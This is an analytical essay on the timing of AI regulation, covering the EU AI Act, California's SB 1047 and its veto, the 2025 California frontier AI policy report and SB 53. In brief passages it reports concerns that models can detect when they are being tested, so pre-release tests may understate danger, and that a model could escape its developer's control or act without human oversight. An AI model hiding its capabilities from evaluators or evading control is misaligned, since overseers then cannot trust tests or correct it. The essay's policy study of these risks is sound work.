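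Jelinek described Collingridge's dilemma, without mentioning him, soon after Parliament's vote in June 2023, before the law passed. He thought the bill could regulate too much and too little at once. He worried about small firms and objected that the bill left the automation of fake news and hate speech to a separate law on online platforms, which did not cover the makers of generative models. He also asked who would bear the cost of regulating early. If a law makes companies liable for risks that are hard to predict, they bear some of the cost of the legislature's own ignorance.

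Writing after the vote, Gstrein and colleagues describe the Act as a shift from reactive to proactive governance. But they also acknowledge that ChatGPT's popularity took legislators by surprise, so "proactive" is a generous description of the rules on general-purpose models, which came after the technology, though perhaps before its worst harms.

*If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights, Is It Innovation* (Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues, 2025) goes further and presents the Act as an answer to the dilemma, early enough to prevent harm and flexible enough to sustain innovation. It attributes this flexibility to regulatory sandboxes, in which companies develop and test systems under a regulator's supervision, and to trials in real conditions, support for small firms and assessments of the effects on fundamental rights. Most of these measures do more to help companies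 adapt to the law than to keep the law current with new technology, although regulators may learn from a sandbox where a rule works badly.

The paper's historical examples are also weak support for acting early. The United States tightened its drug laws after thalidomide had caused severe abnormalities in more than 10,000 babies. Congress created the modern aviation regulator in 1958, after airlines had been carrying passengers for decades. In 1959 roughly one flight in 25,000 in the United States and Canada ended in a fatal crash, and the rate in the United States and the EU has since fallen to about 1 in 29 million. These are good arguments for regulation, but in both cases it worked despite coming late, after people had been harmed.

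### Two readings of one omission

The 2021 bill did not properly cover general-purpose models. Supporters of early law can take this as proof that the EU was right to start when it did. When ChatGPT appeared, the EU already had a bill, politicians who had spent years learning about AI, and considerable agreement on the basics, so it could add rules for the new models in about a year. The bill took 32 months to get from proposal to deal. At that pace, a bill first proposed in mid-2023 would have reached the same point in early 2026.

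Opponents argue that the early law focused on the wrong risks. The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* (2026) offers a comparison from the early days of steam trains, when authorities worried that people would suffocate at speeds above 20 miles an hour and neglected the danger of exploding pressure vessels. The Commission's mistake was milder, because biased credit scoring and faulty diagnostic tools are real problems. But its bill was meant to be future-proof, and it needed major changes within two years.

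The opponents describe the bill more accurately, though the supporters better explain how the EU repaired it. But the repair depended on lucky timing. CEPS judged that the Act was close to ready in late 2022. If the institutions had finished it then, they would have adopted a law regulating uses of AI just as ChatGPT arrived, and any substantial correction would probably have required a new Commission proposal and another round of negotiations. The EU benefited from having started early but not finished. A legislature cannot plan for that combination, so one that starts early should make its law nearly as easy to correct after adoption as the Act was before adoption.

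## The case for binding safety duties before a disaster: California's SB 1047

The drafters of the EU's AI Act were not prepared for general-purpose models. In California, Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote a bill specifically about the most powerful of those models. He published an outline in September 2023 and introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, and both houses of the legislature had passed it by the end of August. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 1047* (2024), describes the bill's targets as models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist".

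### What developers would have had to do

The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost above $100 million. That compute threshold is ten times the EU's, and the committee put it at roughly ten times the computing power behind the most advanced models of the time. Developers would have owed duties at three stages:

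- **Before training:** protect the model against theft and misuse, build the ability to shut it down, and write a safety protocol that set out the tests to run and the conditions for a shutdown. The developer had to publish the protocol, with trade secrets and similar details removed.
- **Before release:** assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", keep records that would let outsiders repeat the tests, and take reasonable care over safeguards. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not release the model.
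- **Afterwards:** hire an independent auditor every year from 2026, file a signed statement of compliance, and report safety incidents to the state attorney general within 72 hours.

Critical harms included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. They also included damage on that scale from a model that acted with little human supervision and did something that would be a crime if a person did it. Harm from information that an ordinary person could find elsewhere did not count.

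The attorney general could seek a fine if a violation caused injury or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The fine for a first violation could reach 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or $10 million if that computing power cost $100 million. Fines for later violations could reach 30 per cent. The attorney general could also ask a court to stop a violation before any harm occurred. Other provisions protected whistleblowers, required cloud companies to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model, and set out plans for a public computing cluster for researchers and startups.

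### "We have a bit of time"

In May 2024, after weeks of criticism on social media, Wiener (2024) conceded in *An Open Letter to the AI Community* that even the most powerful models did not have the hazardous capabilities that worried him. The next generation probably would not have them either, he wrote, and perhaps no frontier model ever would. Advocates of urgent regulation seldom concede this much. Wiener added that "thankfully we have a bit of time."

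This case for SB 1047 is the purest form of the early-window argument because it does not depend on any existing harm. If no model is dangerous yet, the case for a law now has to rest on the advantages of passing it early. Blumenthal and Hawley worried about timing but also complained about liability and self-regulation, and Benifei defended the AI Act as a response to what was already happening.

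Wiener's letter gives some support to each of the argument's four premises. Control would take little extra effort at first, because many of the largest developers already ran tests that would substantially meet the bill's requirements. It would become harder as growing investment and competition pushed companies to put speed ahead of safety. Legislators did not need to know in advance which model would be dangerous, because the tests would show that, and a developer whose model passed would have little more to do. The law could adapt, because it referred developers to industry practice and to guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, instead of listing detailed requirements. Wiener had rejected a licensing system and private lawsuits, both part of the framework that Blumenthal and Hawley proposed.

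The concession also supports the case for waiting. If neither this generation of models nor the next is dangerous, the legislature has time for a year of study. The best reply is that laws take time too. Under SB 1047, the first compulsory audits would have come 28 months after Wiener's outline, even though the legislature moved fairly quickly. The Assembly committee quoted the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, which argued that regulation would almost certainly come too late if governments waited for concrete harms, because policymaking is slow, new models' capabilities are hard to predict, and models spread quickly.

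The argument for acting early is stronger because nobody can reliably recall the copies of a model once its developer publishes it for anyone to download. The window for easy control of that model closes on the day of release. Social media is not a close parallel, since a platform's owner can change the product at any time. The bill's shutdown duty applied only to models and copies that the developer still controlled, a limit that Wiener included to protect open-source development.

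By August, Wiener had shifted his emphasis. *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (Wiener, 2024) cites reports that models were "rapidly approaching a dangerous level of capability" in building biological weapons. He told KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster, that the bill dealt with harms "that people are trying to perpetrate today". These statements are consistent with the open letter, since people may attempt attacks that models cannot yet help with much. But they made the danger sound closer, which was useful against opponents who called it hypothetical.

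### The precedent of privacy and social media

Like the senators in Washington, Wiener appealed to the recent past. Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* reports him saying that society tended to let new technology cause harm and only then fret about it.

The Los Angeles Times made the fullest version of this case in the press in its August 2024 editorial, *Why California should lead on AI regulation*. The editors asked when a government should regulate an emerging technology, and whether anyone could regain control of it after companies had released it. They warned against "sitting on the sidelines for too long" and pointed out that lawmakers were still catching up on data privacy and social media. They agreed that California should also act against present misuse of AI, but thought it still needed to prevent future harm. They added that a state law would press Congress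 to set a national standard and serve as a backstop until it did.

Their two examples show that Congress acted late, but not that earlier laws would have worked better. In *State Senator Scott Wiener on His Controversial AI Bill, SB 1047*, an interview with the legal site Lawfare (Frazier, Wiener and Patja, 2024), Wiener said the technology industry had "incapacitated Congress" and so prevented a federal privacy law. On this view, delay is harmful because companies grow strong enough to block legislation. California's own record complicates the claim, because the state was still able to pass a data privacy law in 2018, when the largest technology companies were already immensely powerful. Wiener recalled that opponents had wrongly predicted that businesses would leave the state.

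Four prominent academics, including two Turing Award winners, argued for the bill without relying on precedent. In *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) admitted that the nature and timing of the risks were uncertain, but thought catastrophe possible within years and concluded that it would be "irresponsible to be underprepared". They added that if the risks were science fiction, companies should not mind being accountable for them. This second argument is less convincing, because developers would have to pay for audits and record-keeping even if the danger never arose.

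### The charge that the bill was premature

Zoe Lofgren of California, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, wrote the most detailed objection. In a letter to Wiener on 7 August, Lofgren (2024) argued that the science of AI safety was "still in its infancy". She said that no standardised test could confirm whether a model was capable of causing a critical harm, yet the bill would make developers liable on the basis of guidance that did not yet exist. She thought the bill neglected demonstrable problems such as discrimination, misinformation and deepfakes in favour of hypothetical ones, and asked the legislature to set it aside for further study. A week later, Lofgren and seven other House Democrats from California repeated the objection to Newsom (Roll Call, *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill*, 2024). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) also called the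 requirements premature.

Wiener replied that a legislature waiting for completely clear standards would never legislate. He also listed nine other California bills on deepfakes, discrimination and similar harms. That answers the complaint about neglect, since a state can regulate deepfakes and biological risks in the same year. Whether legislators knew enough is harder to settle, and the Assembly committee's work on the bill has evidence for both sides.

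An early version let developers avoid most duties by certifying, before training a model, that it would have no hazardous capabilities. The California Chamber of Commerce called this a catch-22, because developers cannot test a model that does not exist. The committee removed the exemption. It also doubted the rule on fine-tuning, which is further training that adjusts a finished model. The original developer would have remained responsible for altered copies until someone had fine-tuned them with nearly a third as much computing as the original training used. Yet OpenAI reported that its models began to change after 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens (fragments of text), whereas a leaked estimate put GPT-4's original training at 13 trillion tokens. The developer would therefore have been responsible for changes that others could make with a tiny fraction of the original effort.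 The final bill kept the threshold but let a state agency revise it from 2027. Lofgren was right that the drafters were working with poor information, although the legislative process caught some of their mistakes.

Other critics wanted the law to intervene later. NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024) objected that the bill regulated the development of models rather than their misuse. The AI developer Anthropic (2024) offered in July to support the bill if legislators amended it. A passage from its letter, quoted in the LessWrong discussion *Re: Anthropic's suggested SB 1047 amendments*, proposes that the state hold companies responsible for actual catastrophes and let them choose their own precautions. Courts could then judge those precautions using evidence from the case, which suits a legislature that knows little. But the threat of a lawsuit deters a company only up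 to the amount it can pay, and a disaster with mass casualties could cost far more.

Wiener accepted several of Anthropic's suggestions. According to Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024), the August amendments dropped a proposed new regulator and narrowed the state's power to act before harm. Anthropic then judged that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. After the amendments, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) still saw no evidentiary basis for "such a restrictive law at this time" and suggested federal controls on the physical tools needed to make weapons. But they supported the bill's protection for whistleblowers and welcomed its new public reporting requirements.

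### Newsom's veto

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, however, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur before taking action". He called for "proactive guardrails" with enforceable consequences, rejected the view that there was no problem to solve, and acknowledged that California might have to act without Congress.

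His objections concerned the form of the law. It covered models based on their cost and computing power, which he thought could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He said it also ignored whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and so imposed strict standards on "even the most basic functions" of a large system. He wanted a framework that could keep pace with a technology "still in its infancy".

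Wiener complained that Newsom had accused the bill of going both too far and not far enough, but the two criticisms are compatible. If size is a poor measure of danger, a law based on size will miss some dangerous models and burden some harmless uses. Newsom's alternative of regulating by setting works for software that screens job applicants or supports a hospital, but someone who asks a general-purpose model for help with a pathogen may not be in a setting that a regulator has classed as high-risk. The EU had already found that rules organised by use fitted such models badly.

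His point about adaptability was only partly fair. He did not mention that a state agency would have updated the bill's compute thresholds every year. But only the legislature could have changed the $100 million cost threshold, so a dangerous model that cost less than that to train would not have been covered until legislators acted.

Newsom also refused to accept a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI, apparently meaning an evidence-based account of where its capabilities were heading. He did not explain what such an analysis would have to show before he would sign a bill. Collingridge distrusted forecasts and would have been wary of this condition.

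By this stage the governor and the bill's author agreed that the state should act before a disaster. They disagreed about which models an early law should cover, how much evidence it needed and how it should adapt. By vetoing the bill, however, the governor in effect chose to wait. Lofgren still wanted further study, so the argument over timing continued.

### From the veto to the working group

In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, published by his office, Senator Scott Wiener said the veto left companies building an extremely powerful technology with "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers". He called any suggestion that the bill lacked an empirical basis "patently absurd", and regretted that the governor's office had not raised its criticisms while there was time to amend the text. But he promised to work with Newsom's experts on new safeguards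 "while we still have an opportunity to act before a catastrophe occurs".

Newsom had named those experts on the day of the veto. According to the Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (2024), they were Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford; Tino Cuéllar, the president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at Berkeley. They were to help develop "workable guardrails", concentrating on the trajectory analysis that Newsom had found missing. Li had already criticized SB 1047 in an op-ed, writing that it would "harm our budding AI ecosystem", as Brice (2024) reported in *Landmark bill aimed at reducing AI's potentially catastrophic danger* before the final vote.

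In their December *Update from the Co-Leads of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, Li, Cuéllar and Chayes (2024) promised a review of the research on frontier models' capabilities and risks, with a draft for public comment early in 2025 and a final version by the summer. The Office of the Governor of California (2025) released the final report on 17 June, less than nine months after the veto. SB 1047's heaviest fines would have applied only to violations from January 2026, after the study was finished, although the bill's duties to plan and test would have started sooner.

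## The case for using the window to gather evidence: the California report of 2025

Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 partly because it lacked an empirical account of where frontier AI was heading. The experts he appointed could not give him one agreed account, because specialists disagreed. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) found some evidence for each of three views: that AI's capabilities would advance slowly, rapidly or extremely rapidly. It advised California to act anyway, starting with rules that would make developers reveal more of what they know. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford and Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment led the writing, under Li, Cuéllar and Chayes. The working group took no position on any particular bill.

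### The evidence dilemma

The group took its central idea from the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a research review that Yoshua Bengio led with 96 experts. That report describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. Precautions taken on thin evidence may prove "ineffective or unnecessary", but waiting for stronger evidence may leave governments unprepared for a sudden leap in what AI can do, and by then nobody may be able to limit the harm.

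In Collingridge's similar dilemma, waiting makes a technology harder to control because industries and habits grow up around it. The evidence dilemma does not require such dependence, since a newly trained model that could help someone make a biological weapon would be dangerous before anyone had built a business on it. Entrenchment also takes years and usually leaves some remedy, even if a difficult one, whereas a sudden leap in capabilities might leave none.

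The two dilemmas also treat early mistakes differently. One treats an unnecessary precaution as wasted effort until someone repeals it, while Collingridge worried that the repeal would be hard. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* came closer to his view, warning that acting too early can lead to "entrenching ineffective interventions".

The evidence dilemma leaves policymakers more room than Collingridge's does to learn about a technology before people depend on it, for instance by testing a model before its release. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* mentions early-warning systems that might ease the dilemma. Some trigger precautions when new evidence of risk appears, and others require developers to show that a model is safe before release. The California group based its advice on this possibility.

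The dilemma is sharpest for harms that nobody has yet seen on a large scale. Drawing on the international review, Bommasani and colleagues separated risks with established evidence, such as scams, biased outputs and non-consensual sexual images, from those with growing but unclear evidence. The second group included AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of human control. Some experts thought these were decades away, while others thought they could cause society-wide harm within months. The evidence was changing as Bommasani and colleagues wrote. In their June text, they reported that OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94 per cent of expert virologists on a test, and that Anthropic had added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them.

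### From a computer worm to a policy window

The group used historical cases to argue that governments should sometimes act before they see harm. Its three main cases were the internet, tobacco and energy, and did not include social media, the standard example in the Senate hearings.

The internet case carries most of the argument about timing. It runs as follows:

1. The US Department of Defense developed the internet for a small community whose members trusted one another. Its designers thought mainly about separate systems and gave less attention to what might happen when many of them connected.
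2. Researchers warned about security. A 1976 article documented 339 computer-related crimes from 1974, with an average loss of $544,000, and suggested improvements.
3. In 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that he meant to count the machines on the internet. It copied itself beyond his control and compromised 5 to 10 per cent of all connected machines within a day.
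4. The authorities dealt with the incident and left the weaknesses in place. Morris became the first person convicted under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, and received probation, a fine and community service.
5. The internet then became commercial. A 2002 study described how many more parties now had a stake in it, including service providers, governments and copyright owners. By this point the flaws had "effectively become locked in".
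6. Early choices therefore shape what later governments can do, and policy windows "do not remain open indefinitely".

Applying this lesson to AI, the group wrote that if the people "whose analysis points to the most extreme risks are right", then the "stakes and costs for inaction" on frontier AI are already "extremely high". It was "uncertain if they will be" right. The group was arguing that a modest chance of a very large loss can justify action, without predicting catastrophe. Whether it does depends on how large the chance is and what burdens the action would impose, and the group estimated neither.

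Some of the historical detail is weak. The group wrote that researchers had identified the weaknesses behind the Morris worm "decades earlier", but the 1976 article came only 12 years before the worm and was about operating systems rather than the internet's protocols. The group put the losses to consumers from the missed opportunity at 0.9 to 4.1 per cent of GDP a year. The government page it cited gives a similar range, but for total US losses to cybercrime. The group did not estimate how much of that crime a better early design would have prevented.

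The Internet Governance Project's *A Review of the Draft Report of the California Working Group* (2025) disputes the whole case under the heading "Really Bad History". Its reviewer points out that in 1975 the internet protocol was six years away and public access was fifteen years away. The Bell telephone monopoly still existed, and personal computers did not. Regulators would have guessed wrong about most of the problems to come. Governments did sponsor an official international protocol for open networks, OSI, but it lost to the one internet engineers already had running. In the reviewer's view, tighter control would have let telephone companies protect their revenue and authoritarian states keep out unwelcome information. Openness brought rapid growth, and engineers dealt with security flaws as they learned about them.

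The reviewer also uses path dependence to argue against early action, because choices made in ignorance will constrain people who know more later. He would limit anticipation to three or four years. His argument is persuasive about 1975 but less so about 1988. By then everyone in the field knew about the worm, and the internet was still mostly a research network, about two years from public access. If there was a good chance to make it safer, it came then, within the reviewer's own limit. Neither side shows whether engineers could have done this without losing what made the network useful.

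Even in 1988, however, the missed chance would have been more for engineers and their funders than for legislators. The government was funding the network and could have asked for a safer design without passing a law. Private companies design frontier models, so a legislature has to compel them from outside, and the internet case has no example of that working. Congress did pass an early law, the 1986 Act, two years before the worm, but it punished intruders and did nothing to secure the machines they broke into.

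Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that AI differs from the internet, because developers can test a model in isolation and control its deployment more closely. They think the principle of acting in anticipation still holds. But this control weakens the comparison, because a company that runs a model on its own computers can alter or withdraw it, which nobody could do with a protocol running on thousands of independent machines. The comparison fits better for models that anyone can download.

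The final step also moves from a technical window to a political one. The internet story shows, at most, that a technical design became harder to change. California's window was a chance to "provide clarity to companies" while officials were paying attention. The group gave no reason why the state's legislators would find it harder to pass a law in two or three years.

### Tobacco and oil

The tobacco case is mainly about hidden evidence. By 1954 an American Cancer Society study had found that smokers had a 52 per cent higher death rate, and in 1964 the US Surgeon General formally linked cigarettes to lung cancer. Tobacco companies had privately reached similar conclusions while they paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty, and one executive wrote that "doubt is our product."

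The first federal rule, in 1966, required each packet to carry one line saying that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". Tobacco companies had lobbied for that line instead of a stronger warning, and had fought a South Dakota bill that would have put a skull and crossbones on the packet. The federal rules then preempted stronger efforts by the states. In 1998 the four largest companies settled with 52 state and territorial attorneys general, at an estimated cost of $200 billion to $240 billion over the first 25 years.

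The group concluded that governments should require transparency early and have someone independent check what companies disclose. But the tobacco case is weak evidence about the early life of a technology, because cigarettes had been on sale for generations. The first law was also part of the problem, since it was weak and blocked stronger ones. A legislature that rushes to use a policy window may prevent others from using it, especially if its law overrides those of lower levels of government.

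The energy case follows the same pattern on a larger scale. In 1968 researchers working for the American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's trade association, linked rising carbon dioxide to rising temperatures and thought its concentration could realistically increase by 25 per cent by 2000. Later projections by ExxonMobil's scientists proved 63 to 83 per cent accurate. In 1980 an engineer told a private task force of the institute that climate change could "bring world economic growth to a halt". Six months later the institute published a booklet that promoted the expansion of fossil fuels and played down the risk.

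Bommasani and colleagues argue that independent assessment could have helped governments make better decisions. It might have, but they also report that the companies' findings matched those of academics, who had no reason to hide theirs. Governments therefore had much of the evidence and still did little. The same is true of tobacco after 1964. Both cases show why it is foolish to rely on companies' public statements, but they also suggest that better evidence alone does not bring about a law.

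The energy case is a stronger argument for using predictions. Climate models gave useful warnings decades before the worst effects. The Stern Review, commissioned by the British government, later used economic modelling to estimate that cutting emissions would cost about 1 per cent of global GDP a year, while failing to do so would cause long-term losses of 5 per cent and possibly up to 20 per cent. The group wanted AI policy to make similar use of forecasts and of deliberate attempts to make models misbehave. It observed that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would do great damage. But physics makes that prediction reliable, whereas the group itself called the testing of AI models "nascent and ad hoc".

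### Late rules that worked

The group added three examples of successful regulation, and two of them are evidence against hurrying. Volvo introduced the modern three-point seat belt in 1959, but the US government did not require belts in all new cars until 1968. In 1984, when New York became the first state to make people wear them, a poll found that 65 per cent of Americans still opposed such laws. The federal road safety agency estimates that belts have nevertheless saved more than 8,900 lives a year over the past four decades. Building codes developed even more gradually, through what the group calls "significant trial and error", and Californians now take for granted that a stair will be no more than 7.5 inches high.

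The third example, pesticides, shows how regulators can correct earlier decisions. They re-evaluate products as the science improves, and can grant conditional approval or emergency exemptions so that farmers do not lose a crop.

Bommasani and colleagues answered the objection about seat belts by saying that AI changes many times faster than cars did, which leaves society "just a fraction of the time". They also noted that drivers can reduce their own risk by buckling up, but nobody can opt out of what AI does to a whole society. Both points are reasonable, but the seat belt shows that delay can be deadly without making a remedy harder to apply. People died in cars without belts, yet manufacturers could add a belt to a new car in 1968 about as easily as in 1960. Delay did make the internet harder to secure, because securing it meant changing software on machines that belonged to a great many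 people.

Only some AI safety measures can be added later. A company can add a filter or a reporting line to a finished product, as carmakers added seat belts, but it cannot protect a model after someone has stolen it. An argument from lock-in should specify which measures it covers, and the California report mostly does not specify them.

The choice of cases makes the argument look stronger than it is. The group looked for "critical junctures when regulation could have had a counterfactual impact", and presented this as a way to make its comparisons rigorous. This is a sensible way to study how delay causes harm, but it cannot show how often that happens, because in all three main cases somebody gave a warning that proved right and serious damage followed. A fairer sample would include warnings that proved wrong and early rules that did harm. The EU's biofuel targets would belong in it,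 and so would OSI if the Internet Governance Project's account is correct. Some commenters on the draft similarly complained that the cases generally described policy successes and left out failures.

### Rules that produce evidence

The group responded to the evidence dilemma by proposing early legislation to gather evidence. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) had made the same proposal four months earlier in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*. They argued that defenders of tobacco and fossil fuels had used calls for "evidence-based policy" to delay regulation, and that the first aim of AI regulation should therefore be to help people find and study the risks. They set out 15 goals for doing so, and judged that seven jurisdictions, including the EU, China and the United States, could do substantially more to meet them.

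Like the measures Toner proposed to the Senate, these rules require little foresight. If they prove unnecessary, companies will have done some extra paperwork, but nobody will have banned a useful product.

Bommasani and colleagues used a 2024 index that scored 14 major developers on how much they disclosed. The average score was 34 per cent for training data, 31 per cent for measures to reduce risk, and 15 per cent for the effects of models after release. The group wanted more public information on all three, as well as on security and pre-release tests. They believed companies could provide this at little cost because they already produced much of it for their own use.

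The tobacco industry's history had shown that disclosure needs checking, and the group called its approach "trust but verify". Outside researchers would do much of the verifying. But many companies' terms of service forbid research into their models' flaws, so researchers risk losing access or being sued. The group proposed a legal safe harbour for those acting in good faith, which more than 350 researchers and campaigners had requested in 2024. It also wanted whistleblower protections to cover more than lawbreaking, because a company that releases a model in breach of its own safety policy may not have broken any law.

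To track harms after release, the group recommended a government incident-reporting system like those for aviation and vaccines. Reporting would be mandatory for developers and voluntary for users. The definition of an incident would start narrow, to keep trivial reports from obscuring serious ones, and officials would widen it as they learned. Unlike most kinds of rule, such a system can detect harms that no legislator thought to list. But it needs people to read the reports, and the federal cybersecurity agency expected its own scheme to cost billions of dollars over ten years. Doctors and companies also report less than they should, even where the law requires it.

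The case for starting early is stronger here than in the internet story. An incident that nobody records this year will be hard to study later, so each year without reporting loses evidence for good. In its comments on the draft, the Center for Democracy & Technology (2025), a civil liberties group, added that transparency might become harder to obtain, because a delay to meet disclosure rules costs a company more as its models earn more money, and admitting what they can do hurts its reputation more as they become more hazardous. The comments cite reports that Google had already failed to publish safety information it had promised in 2023. If these pressures keep growing, companies will resist a disclosure law more strongly the longer a legislature waits.

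Evidence rules offer much less protection against the sudden leap that makes the evidence dilemma so worrying. An incident report would come after the disaster. Tests before release might give warning, but Bommasani and colleagues noted new findings that models can often detect when they are being tested, so a test may understate the danger. None of the group's proposals would oblige the state to act on what it learned.

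### Thresholds that can move

A disclosure law must define whom it covers. Newsom had objected to SB 1047's reliance on size and cost, and the group examined four kinds of threshold.

| What the threshold measures | Example | When the developer knows | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company | Number of employees | Before training | Misses small firms with powerful models |
| The cost of the model | Computing power used in training | Roughly, before training | Predicts risk poorly and goes out of date |
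| The model's abilities | Score on a test of hacking skill | After training | Experts do not agree on which tests to trust |
| The model's impact | Number of commercial users | After release | Developers may not know, especially for open models |

The metrics that track danger most closely become available last. A rule on handling training data, for example, cannot depend on the number of users, because training ends before anyone can count them. Thresholds based on training compute are cruder but give developers advance notice. Bommasani and colleagues therefore advised against using training compute alone, and suggested it might work best as a cheap first filter for models that deserve a closer look.

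Like Altman in 2023, the group expected any compute threshold to go out of date as training became more efficient. Developers were also moving some of the computing from training to when a model answers a question. The group recommended that lawmakers provide a way to update the threshold and to replace compute as the measure. SB 1047 would have let an agency change its compute thresholds, but an agency that can only change a number cannot respond if computing power stops being a useful guide.

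The group did not say who should make these changes, although Arnold, Bullock and colleagues (2025), in *LawAI's Comments on the Draft Report*, had urged it to treat that question as a critical part of the design. They recommended that a law name a capable body to keep its coverage up to date, give that body the information and expertise it needs, and require periodic reviews. Without a named body, the legislature has to make the changes itself, which is usually the slowest option.

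### Comments on the draft

The group published a draft on 18 March 2025 and invited comments until 8 April. It received more than 60 submissions, with academics, businesses and civil society groups each sending at least a quarter. The draft pleased people who had disagreed about SB 1047. Dean Ball, a researcher who had welcomed the veto, called it a "promising step", while Wiener said it continued the "urgent conversations" his bill had begun, according to SiliconANGLE's *Report co-authored by Fei-Fei Li stresses need for AI regulations* (2025). Anthropic welcomed the emphasis on transparency, which it called a potentially "low-cost, high-impact" way to build evidence. People can agree more easily on gathering evidence than on a duty to prevent harm, since each side can expect the findings to support its view.

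Others were less satisfied. The AI Alliance, which promotes open-source AI, asked the working group to explain why existing laws were not enough. In its *Feedback on the Draft Report by Joint California Policy Working Group*, the alliance agreed that early design choices have lasting effects, but saw this as a reason for flexible policies that support open research. The Center for Democracy & Technology feared that vague requirements would lead to "transparency-washing", in which companies publish disclosures that change nothing. It pointed out that developers now improve models through frequent small updates, so a rule tied to major releases could miss a large change made gradually. It also warned that mandatory disclosure might violate the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech.

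The June version added a discussion of that constitutional problem, with advice that courts are more likely to uphold a duty to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information. It also contained more evidence of risk, more on relations between state and federal law, a stronger case for defining incidents narrowly at first, and sharper criticism of compute thresholds. The group's most quoted sentence changed slightly. In March it had referred to "those who speculate about the most extreme risks", as SiliconANGLE reported at the time. In June it referred instead to people whose "analysis" pointed to such risks. The June version kept the admission of uncertainty and the disputed account of the internet.

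The final version still barely addressed whether people should be able to sue AI companies for harm. In *California Governor's Report Sidesteps AI Liability*, Stein and Harris (2025), the latter of whom had reviewed the draft, thought this omission would stall liability legislation until at least 2026. They compared Newsom's decision to commission a study, whatever his intentions, to the "deny and delay playbook" of the tobacco and fossil fuel industries, and asked how much harm would be enough when scams, deepfakes and discrimination were already well documented.

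Their criticism is fair for harms that people already understand, where another study adds little. It applies less well to biological attacks or loss of control, where evidence was still limited. It also applies more to the group's nine months of study than to its advice, which included a binding duty to disclose and so went beyond asking for more research. Even Stein and Harris thought legislators could read the group's principles as support for several pending bills, including Wiener's SB 53. By September, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) was describing SB 53 as an attempt to carry out the group's recommendations.

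## The reasons given for the California and New York laws of 2025

Scott Wiener tried again with SB 53 before the governor's experts had finished their study. In Frazier, Rozenshtein and Wiener's *Sen. Scott Wiener on California Senate Bill 53* (2025), a Lawfare interview, he recalls starting with whistleblower protections and a plan for a public computing cluster, CalCompute, which were the two least controversial parts of SB 1047. After the experts reported, he added duties to disclose safety practices and report incidents. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes it as the first state statute specifically about the safety and transparency of frontier AI.

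The working group had argued that early choices constrain later ones and that policy windows close. The official reasons for SB 53 included very little of this, but in New York the sponsors of the RAISE Act cited the closing window to promote their own bill.

### What SB 53 requires

The law covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, which was also SB 1047's compute threshold. Its heavier duties fall on "large" frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. The enacted text, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in a database of AI laws, creates four main duties:

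- Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework describes how they test for dangerous capabilities, decide whether their safeguards are good enough for release, protect unreleased models from theft, and manage the risks of models they use only inside the company. They must review it every year and explain any material change within 30 days.
- Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new model. Smaller ones give basic facts, such as the model's intended uses. Large ones add summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how far outside evaluators took part.
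- Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.
- Developers may not silence or punish employees responsible for safety risks who report a specific and substantial danger to the public. Wiener stressed that this protects people who report dangerous conduct even when it breaks no law.

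The act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model would have to do so by helping with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation from a large developer, which is less than 0.2 per cent of the developer's annual revenue. The penalty clause does not cover smaller frontier developers.

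Unlike SB 1047, SB 53 does not bar the release of a model that poses an unreasonable risk. Wiener told Lawfare that a liability law "didn't fly", so he wrote one about transparency. By his account, a company without a safety policy can say so and face the backlash. The text looks stricter, because it requires large developers to write a framework and allows the attorney general to fine those that violate their own. But the framework doesn't have to meet any safety standard, so a company could comply by making modest promises and keeping them.

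### The legislature's findings

California's legislators opened the act with 16 findings. In one they credit the working group with "sound principles", and in several others they repeat the group's wording. Bommasani and colleagues had set out eight principles, five of which have counterparts in the findings.

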